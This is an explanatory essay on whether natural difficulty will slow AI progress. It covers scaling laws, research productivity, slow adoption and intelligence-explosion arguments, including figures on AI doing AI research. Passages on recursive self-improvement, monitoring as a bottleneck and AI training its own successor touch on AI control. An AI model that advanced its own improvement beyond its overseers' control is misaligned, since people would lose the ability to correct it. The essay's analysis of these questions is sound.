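# Whether Natural Difficulty Limits the Pace of AI Development

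## What natural difficulty is and how it could slow AI

How fast artificial intelligence (AI) improves depends partly on how hard the remaining problems are and partly on what people decide to do about them. Natural difficulty is the work, materials and time a problem requires regardless of what people decide. Some technologies have advanced slowly because of natural difficulty, and others because people chose not to pursue them.

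Which of the two will govern AI became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, both called for slower development. Amodei heads Anthropic and Pachocki is chief scientist of OpenAI, two of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Amodei wants pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Pacing is needed only if natural difficulty won't soon slow the field by itself. People who expect the research to get hard enough, soon enough, therefore disagree with Amodei and Pachocki about the facts, not just about policy. Others doubt that any agreement to slow down would hold.

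### Four forms of difficulty

Some things are physically or logically impossible. For example, no kettle can bring a liter of water from room temperature to a boil with less than about 335 kilojoules of heat.

Scarce materials are an easier obstacle to overcome. Helium, for example, comes from a small number of gas fields and is used both to fill party balloons and to cool hospital scanners. A buyer who pays more can get helium, but this leaves less for others until a company opens a new field or finds a substitute.

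Discoveries also tend to take more work as people use up the easy ones. A household that wants a smaller heating bill starts by closing the windows, which is free, then moves on to draft strips and finally to wall insulation. It can keep saving more, but each further saving costs more than the last.

Natural difficulty also comes from waiting and from skills that people learn only by doing. Doubling wages doesn't shorten the time either one takes. For example, a hard cheese needs a year in the cellar, and an apprentice cheesemaker needs several seasons to learn by hand what the recipe leaves out.

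The AI industry has a great deal of money, but how much money helps varies widely among these obstacles. It can't overcome an impossibility, and it does little to shorten a wait. It works fairly well against scarcity and costly discovery, as long as the budget keeps growing.

### Pace, ceiling and the other reasons for slowness

A technology's pace is how fast it improves, and its ceiling is the highest level it can ever reach. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond the human level, likewise separates how smart machines can get in principle from how quickly they will get smarter. A distant ceiling may have no effect on pace. The speed of light limits how fast anything can travel, for example, but trains are far too slow for it to matter. So even a correct argument that physics or mathematics limits what AI can ultimately do is little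 reassurance about the next five years unless the limit is close to what AI can already do. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, though they are sure it would never become all-powerful.

Progress can also be slow for reasons other than difficulty. Suppose that three neighbors have no swimming pool. One lives on solid rock, another promised the people next door not to dig, and the third doesn't swim. Only the first faces natural difficulty. The second is showing deliberate restraint, a choice by people, companies or states to forgo, delay or slow a technology they could pursue. The third has no demand for a pool. We can tell these cases apart by asking what would have to change for each neighbor to get one. The second would have a pool within weeks of a change of mind, whereas the first would still have to get through the rock.

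Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, so lack of demand is plainly not what limits AI at present. Restraint is harder to distinguish from difficulty, because a difficulty is sometimes the reason people hold back. Pachocki expects that confidence in monitoring (checking what AI systems are doing and why) will increasingly be the bottleneck on AI progress. Monitoring is a hard problem, but a developer who didn't care about it could go on training stronger models without solving it, so it slows AI only where someone decides to wait for a solution. Scarcity can also result from a choice. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips partly because the United States restricts their export, a policy that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to keep.

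### How developers build a model

Four inputs go into a modern AI model. Compute is the computing power, counted in arithmetic operations, that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Data is mostly text and code that people wrote. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model. Researchers find the algorithms and decide which experiments to run.

Several of these have grown quickly and steadily. According to Genewein and colleagues, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before for six decades. Investment grows 2.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained from a fixed amount of compute, improves about threefold. Together these factors multiply to a little over 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", the amount of computing the old methods would have needed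 for the same result. They call this estimate conservative and stress that every factor is uncertain.

The inputs also depend on one another. A new idea about training is of little use until researchers have the compute to test it. Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers make while scaling up, since algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute.

Building a model has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a vast body of text through a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds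 that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from this simple process, and that the many other techniques mostly harness it.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model tries tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and the developer adjusts it based on how well it did. Sebastian Raschka writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it get at that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to real work. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute use.

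Each form of difficulty has an obvious way in:

- **Impossibility** matters mainly for the ceiling. Take the problem of finding the shortest delivery route through a long list of towns. Every known exact method needs an amount of work that explodes as the list grows, so adding computers barely helps, and people settle for good approximations. An AI system would have to settle too.
- **Scarcity** could affect chips, electricity and good human writing. Genewein and colleagues think that developers may get past a shortage of text fairly smoothly, by training models on data that the models generate through their own activity.
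- **Costlier discovery** would show up in the algorithms, if each further gain in efficiency took more researchers and more experiments than the one before.
- **Waiting** enters wherever something has to run its course. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and nobody can read off the result before the run has got there. Even AI researchers working at superhuman speed, Genewein and colleagues point out, would have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips.

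Reinforcement learning also requires scoring a model's attempts, which is harder for some tasks than others. A computer can check a program in seconds, but finding out whether a business plan works may take years. Pachocki concedes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

### Pretraining loss and its power law

Pretraining is the stage where researchers have most precisely measured how the resources needed for further progress grow. They use pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that the developer kept out of training. It is measured before any further training, and a lower loss means better predictions.

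Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 if the probability is one half, 2.30 if it is one tenth, and zero if it is one. The loss is the average of these values over every token in the held-out text.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues were the first to observe systematically, in 2020, that loss falls along a regular curve as developers add compute, data or model size, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) recounts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the basic form:

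L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute and L is the loss. L∞ is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used. One reason to expect a floor is that text contains things nobody could predict, such as next week's lottery numbers. The loss above the floor is the reducible loss, and it shrinks as a power of compute. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks.

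For language models α is small. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts it at roughly one twentieth, or 0.05, with much the same result whether or not the fit allows for a floor. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), which is 0.891. That is a reduction of about 11%. Starting from a reducible loss of 1, the sequence runs like this:

| Compute | Reducible loss | Fall from the row above |
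|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 |

Each further 11% cut in the reducible loss takes ten times as much compute as the total so far, and halving it takes about a millionfold increase. For the loss to fall by the same absolute amount each time, 0.109, compute must grow by a factor of 10 for the first step, about 13.5 for the second and about 20 for the third.

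The power law sets how much compute each step of progress takes, but how long a step takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer takes one 11% step every year for as long as that growth continues. If investment and algorithms stood still and only hardware improved, by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same step would take nearly six years.

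The scaling law is also not a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model because different experiments give different slopes, and in late 2025 *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* still described the reason for the pattern as unclear. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) has since made some progress by predicting how loss falls as the amount of training text grows, using only properties measured in the text itself. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is about 0.14, which fits the experimental results. At that rate, ten times the text removes about 28% of the reducible loss. If the result carries over to frontier models, part of the slope comes from language itself and developers can't change it, though they can still lower the whole curve with better algorithms.

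### Why a small fall in loss can matter a great deal

An 11% cut in loss from ten times the compute may matter more than it seems to, because loss is an average per token and useful work takes thousands of tokens.

The probability that a model assigns to a passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens, so small gains multiply. If the average loss per token on a 1,000-token passage falls by just 0.01, the probability of the passage rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The model's success rate doesn't rise by the same factor, because many different texts can solve the same problem. But the same multiplication applies to any job with many steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 100 steps without a mistake about 13% of the time, and raising its accuracy to 99.5% per step increases that to about 61%.

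Averages also hide how well a model predicts the most important tokens. In a printed solution to a geometry problem, most of the words are routine, and a weak model predicts them well. The few that say which line to draw contain the insight, but getting them right hardly changes the average. In OpenAI's own figures, a difference of only about 0.15 separates GPT-4 from the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Some sudden jumps in test scores may be less dramatic than they look, since a test that gives no credit for a nearly right answer can make steady improvement look sudden, but the jump still matters to someone who needs the right answer.

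Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability. Jared Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much loss leaves out, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as they did for the best downloadable reasoning models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether frontier developers' closed models behave the same way. If they do, AI would keep improving fairly quickly even if pretraining loss stopped falling.

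## The view that difficulty will keep AI's pace manageable

People who expect difficulty to keep AI's pace manageable take most of their evidence from outside AI and seldom rely on the slope of pretraining loss. They point out that research in older fields has become more expensive, and that hospitals, companies and laboratories take years to put an invention to use. A few go further and hold that human-like AI is mathematically out of reach.

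### Discovery gets costlier

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares how quickly various technologies improved with how much research went into them. It defines research productivity as a technology's yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% a year, and decades later the same 2% takes 400 researchers, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. The number of researchers is how many the research spending could have hired at a skilled worker's wage, rather than a headcount, so money spent on laboratory equipment counts too.

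Computer chips are a well-known example of progress getting harder. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doublings continued for over four decades, but by the end each one took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Crops and medicines show the same pattern. Yields of the main American crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, at a fairly steady rate, while research on better corn and soybean seed grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on medicines rose about ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, while the number of new drugs American regulators approved each year less than doubled. Across the American economy, they estimate that research productivity fell by about 5% a year, enough to halve it roughly every 14 years.

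The history of computer chips gives mixed support to the view that difficulty will slow AI. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double chip density rose eighteenfold over roughly 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. Chip companies added the extra research every time, and the doublings stayed on schedule. If they had kept the research workforce of 1971, the last doubling would have taken about 36 years instead of two. Rising difficulty increased the research required long before it slowed progress, so anyone who correctly predicted in 1971 that chips would become much harder to improve would have been wrong to forecast a slowdown on that basis.

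Chip research had to grow by only about 7% a year to keep up with rising difficulty. Investment in AI hardware is growing 2.5-fold a year, which could offset a far steeper rise. The strongest counterargument is that no budget can grow like that for long, and that rising difficulty will slow progress once spending levels off. This reasoning is sound, but it makes the slowdown depend on when spending, or what it buys, stops growing. AI systems that do research could also add to the research effort directly, whereas chips have done so only indirectly.

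### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Some economists doubt that discovery is getting harder. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains that the method of Bloom and colleagues relies on an equation in which productivity growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. Nobody observes research productivity directly, so the method calculates it by dividing productivity growth by the number of researchers. If a new regulation or a lack of competition holds back growth, calculated research productivity therefore falls even if researchers are having as many good ideas as ever.

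Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured ideas separately from growth in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched patents to census records covering all private American employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, as did measures of patent quality, including how often other firms cited a patent. Earlier economists had found a decline partly because they studied only publicly traded companies, which hold a shrinking share of American patents.

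Fort and colleagues also estimated how a given firm's patenting changed when it spent more on research. Their figures imply that a firm that doubled its research budget in the late 1970s later received about 20% more patents, while a firm that did so by 2016 received about 39% more. Returns to extra spending still diminish, but less sharply than before. Firms' own ideas continued to predict higher sales throughout the period, but growth weakened because other factors lowered sales, especially after 2002.

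Fort and colleagues concede that patents cover only some ideas, and their reply works better against the economy-wide figure than against the chip figure. The number of transistors on a chip is an engineering quantity, so weak competition or new rules can't easily explain why doubling it came to require 18 times as much research. AI developers also measure their progress in engineering terms, so chips are probably the closer precedent for how hard AI research will get. For the wider economy, though, Fort and colleagues make it plausible that much of the drag on growth comes after the discovery.

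### The slow world outside the laboratory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to meet its main obstacles there too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would transform the economy and society over decades rather than years. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its effects will arrive as fast as people and organizations change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

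People who hold this view divide AI's path into society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns the methods into products, and people then adopt the products and adapt to them. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, gives an example of each stage: a language model, a code editor that uses it, individuals who make simple apps with the editor, and a world of highly personalized software. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't speed up the later stages much.

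According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospitals' attempts to predict conditions such as sepsis with AI. These attempts often failed in real use. Hospitals move slowly because test scores don't reveal that kind of failure, and discovering it in practice could harm patients. Self-driving cars took far longer than their developers had expected because so many unusual things happen on roads. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once advised medical schools to stop training radiologists, but the journalist Derek Thompson reports that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising.

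Changing a product can shorten some delays in AI adoption, even when users seem slow to change their habits. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that the daily share of ChatGPT users who used the company's reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among paying ones. Reasoning models had been available for most of a year, but the increase came within days of the release of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning without the user having to choose it.

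Science has its own bottlenecks, steps whose slowness limits the whole process however fast the rest becomes. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang gathered many of the arguments in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023). One of their examples is research that consists of summarizing papers and moving fluids between test tubes. Even if AI does all the summarizing, somebody still has to handle the test tubes before there can be a next paper. Suppose a plant-breeding project takes two months of reading and analysis and six months of growing plants. If AI does the reading and analysis a hundred times faster, the project shrinks from eight months to just over six, and making that work a million times faster instead saves less than another day.

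Ramani and Wang also stress tacit knowledge, which experts have but never write down. Many questions that an expert could answer at once have no good answer on the internet. An AI system would have to pick up such knowledge by working in the real world, and could learn only as fast as that work allows.

Recent survey evidence fits this picture. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The growing backlog suggests that faster thinking alone won't speed up a laboratory by the same factor.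 It doesn't mean science has slowed down, because the scientists may be testing as many ideas as before, or more, and choosing them from a longer list.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's position has moved somewhat. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that society needn't worry so much about how fast capabilities develop, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They held that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, since many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, a system can't remove a law that forbids it to sign contracts by redesigning itself.

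By July 2026, the framework had an explicit condition. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research better still. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and doubts that any milestone inside a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work.

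In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization, STABL, to study the bottlenecks. They now say outright that they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but society to transform slowly. They also treat bottlenecks as problems to work on rather than rely on for protection. For example, if clinical trials would delay new medicines that AI helped to find, they want to know whether regulators could make trials faster.

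Narayanan and Kapoor are often cited against those who fear rapid AI progress, but most of the limits they describe slow AI's effects, not its development. Some of these limits, such as licensing rules, also come from people's choices rather than from natural difficulty.

### AI development is mostly digital

Slow adoption in factories and hospitals does little to slow AI research, because so much of that research happens on computers. Testing a new training method mainly requires compute, not the patients that a drug trial needs. AI companies are also the first users of their own models. An engineer at a frontier developer can start using a new model the day it works, without waiting for a regulator, a purchasing department or a factory redesign.

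AI developers have been quick to adopt AI in their own work. Anthropic announced in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report for Anthropic that the company's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects a loop of recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to end with models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgments about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

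Those who expect difficulty to slow AI development reply that writing code is only one part of research, and an easily checked one. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) conduct open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers rejected the papers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) ran a more precise test, asking agents to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

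Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, takes the middle position that self-improvement is real and will probably bring a year or more of rapid progress, but won't lead to a sudden takeoff. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more skeptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies. Company researchers see more of the newest systems, but they also have more reason to believe in them. The sample is also small, and 157 of the 182 invited researchers didn't take part.

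The test by Owen and Bye shows that in 2026 AI could not yet replace the people who think of new methods, but it doesn't show that this obstacle will last. A better model wouldn't remove some bottlenecks in a hospital, such as the time a patient takes to recover. But poor research judgment is a shortcoming of the model itself, and models have been improving fast.

### The claim that learning human-like behavior is intractable

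*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), makes the much stronger claim that creating human-like cognition by machine learning is intractable, and offers a mathematical proof. "Intractable" means that the time needed grows so steeply with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish.

One argument for this view involves a hypothetical engineer who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw as many error-free examples as needed, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that chooses a human-like behavior more often than random choice would. Any margin over chance is enough, provided it doesn't shrink to practically nothing as situations become more complex.

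The proof works by connecting this task to one that is already notorious for its difficulty:

1. Suppose that some fast procedure could always find the engineer's program.
2. The engineer could then use it to tell apart two kinds of data: data that some short program reproduces perfectly, and data that no short program predicts better than chance. It would be enough to run the procedure, try the resulting program on fresh examples and see whether it beat chance.
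3. But no fast method can always tell these two kinds apart, unless fast randomized methods can also solve every problem in the large class NP, which includes a version of the delivery-route problem.
4. Hardly any computer scientist believes that they can, although nobody has proved it. If they can't, the fast procedure doesn't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys" that look human-like without being so.

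In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) traces the proof's weakness to an assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast procedure works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviors, but it gives no reason to think that the particular pattern of human behavior is among the hard ones.

No file compression method can shorten every possible file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. But ordinary text compresses very well because it is full of regularities, so compression is useful even though most possible files are random noise.

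Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. The first is defining "human-like" precisely enough to prove things about it. The second is inductive bias, the tendency of any learning system to favor some patterns over others. A neural network that does badly on arbitrary data may do well on human behavior if its biases suit that behavior, and a proof would have to rule this out for the systems developers use.

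The success of language models is further evidence against applying the theorem to human behavior. People continue texts, and the theorem concerns any real improvement on chance. A random guess among 100,000 tokens gives each one a probability of 0.001%. Language models from several years ago already gave the correct token a probability of more than 10% on a typical measure. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly reply that text is a small part of human behavior, but then the theorem has little to do with the pace of AI, because a system doesn't have to resemble a human mind to write software, do mathematics or cause harm.

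### Forecasts of a wall that failed

Less formal predictions that AI was about to stall have a poor record. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Marcus mainly criticized the models as unreliable, and that criticism has held up better than the title's suggestion that progress was stalling.

Ramani and Wang collected several more warnings in The Gradient in 2023. They cited an analysis concluding that another tenfold increase in compute would require hundreds of billions of dollars of extra hardware, which was "not practical". Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft went on to make about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025 alone, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Ramani and Wang also cited a forecast that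 good text could run out by 2026. Progress has continued, whether or not developers are short of text. They wondered whether OpenAI was in no hurry to train GPT-5 because increasing scale had stopped bringing gains. GPT-5 appeared in 2025. They also quoted two forecasters who listed AI drivers among the things that engineers had "comprehensively failed" to make. As of November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

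The release of GPT-5 then disappointed many people and set off another round of doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay, but told these new readers that they had probably misunderstood it, because its thesis had never depended on models ceasing to improve. Genewein and colleagues recount that within about a year, AI systems had produced a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

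AI progress could still hit a wall, and Genewein and colleagues think it quite possible that current methods will reach their "natural" limits by the end of the decade. But a forecaster who predicts a wall now should explain why similar reasoning failed in 2022 and 2023. It usually failed because forecasters saw a real obstacle but underestimated how much money and ingenuity would go into getting around it, as someone might have done with chips in 1971.

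Forecasts that AI would quickly change the world have done badly too. Ramani and Wang cite a review of 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960. All 27 that had come due by 2023 were wrong. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate, but his predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as he has conceded. The record therefore supports the claim that society changes slowly and unpredictably more than it supports the claim that AI itself is about to slow down.

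### Resilience instead of restriction

Because Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise mainly in deployment, they want governments to act mainly there. Their central idea is resilience, which Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes as a system's capacity to deal with harm. For example, a city can limit flood damage without stopping the rain or predicting the date or size of the next flood, by building drains, training rescue crews and keeping the hospital on high ground.

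*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) contrasts resilience, which spreads defenses across society, with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. It argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one capable model leaks, or one country declines to cooperate, the protection is gone. According to the paper, governments have neglected resilience partly because imposing rules on a few AI companies is easier than improving ordinary policymaking. If they continue to neglect it, they may have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

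Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates of the chance of catastrophe. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but nobody has comparable records for AI disasters. They also think drastic restrictions would do real damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology, since the likely problems would then be familiar, such as inequality.

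Much of this advice would make sense whether models improve quickly or slowly. Hospitals and power companies, for example, need better defenses against AI-assisted attacks either way. The inference that governments can leave development alone is disputed. It holds only if defenders have enough time to prepare between a capability's appearance and its dangerous use, and if the public can see the capability coming.

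Both conditions are weakest inside the AI companies. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected developers to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. A company that uses a model to build the next one has already deployed it, without the slow steps that would give hospitals, regulators and everyone else time to adapt.

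## The view that people must set the pace because AI can outrun difficulty

Chip companies kept Moore's law going by adding researchers, and only people could do the research. A researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and faster chips don't shorten that time. Even in a field as rich as chipmaking, research effort grew by only about 7% a year.

Some AI researchers and executives think AI will remove this limit. They accept that AI research keeps getting harder, but they still want people to slow it down on purpose. Their argument goes like this:

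1. Whether a field speeds up or slows down depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.
2. In earlier fields effort grew slowly, because only people could do the research. Rising difficulty was therefore enough to keep progress steady or slow it down.
3. AI systems are beginning to do AI research. Once they can do nearly all of it, every better or cheaper system will add to the research effort, so effort will grow along with the technology.
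4. If effort then grows faster than difficulty, progress will accelerate until it nears a physical limit or developers run short of something else, such as compute.
5. Difficulty won't keep the pace manageable in the meantime, so people will have to.

A lot depends on the "if" in step 4. Suppose that 1,000 researchers need a year to make an improvement that halves the computing it takes to run an AI researcher, and that the next improvement takes 50% more work. 1,000 people would need 18 months for the second improvement. But if the researchers were AIs, the chips that ran 1,000 of them could now run 2,000, who would need only nine months. The third improvement, at 50% more work again, would take them less than seven months. If each improvement instead takes three times as much work as the one before, even the growing AI workforce slows down, needing 18 months for the second improvement and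 27 for the third.

### The intelligence explosion, from 1965 to 2026

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the core of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people could. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

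I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow, but he skipped step 4. A machine that can design a better machine might still take longer to make each improvement than it took to make the last.

The modern version of the argument is more careful. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The 22 authors include Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and say an explosion could be prevented by obstacles such as diminishing returns, a shortage of compute and the length of training runs. But they think the available estimates suggest that AI could overcome diminishing returns once it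 does all the research.

Good's machine had to be better than people at everything, but Chan and colleagues' argument requires only that AI become expert at AI research. That may be among the first jobs AI takes over, since it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. They concentrate on software because a company can use a better model to help develop the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

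They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI's computing power for running models can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier developers now employ.

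The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts all the computing OpenAI has for running models, including what its customers use. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that millions of AI researchers would duplicate some of one another's work. Still, even a tenth of the low estimate would give a company 200,000 researchers. They add that, at full automation, today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the American research population took seven decades to grow that much.

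### How much AI research AI already does

Claude's share of Anthropic's new code grew from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues.

The second figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much of the work in each category AI was doing, and a separate Claude model graded AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. The 26% is work that AI led, meaning it did most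 of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. AI either collaborated with people on or led more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

The 26% figure would be more reliable if something other than Claude had graded Claude's contribution. But even if it were accurate, it wouldn't mean that research had become much faster. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only about 35% faster. If AI did 90%, the project would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. So most of the acceleration in Good's argument would come from automating the last few percent of the work, unless AI also made people much faster at their part.

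The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Clark. They say this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and report that human review of all the new code has become a bottleneck. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning, Fortune (2026) reported.

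Planning depends on research judgment, which AI agents seemed to lack when Owen and Bye asked them to devise a new training method. Anthropic has tested this judgment more narrowly. Favaro and Clark describe 129 moments at which one of the company's researchers had taken a wrong turn. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was told the outcome, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. The best model from November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best from April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

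However, these were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgment is improving, but it was still well below that of a good researcher who is choosing well.

AI does much better once people have set the goal. In another Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

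Favaro and Clark argue that AI could greatly speed up research without ever developing good judgment. Most progress, they write, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while brilliant new ideas come years apart. If they are right, people could keep choosing every research direction and still see much faster progress. But a completely self-sustaining loop would need AI to make those choices too. Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

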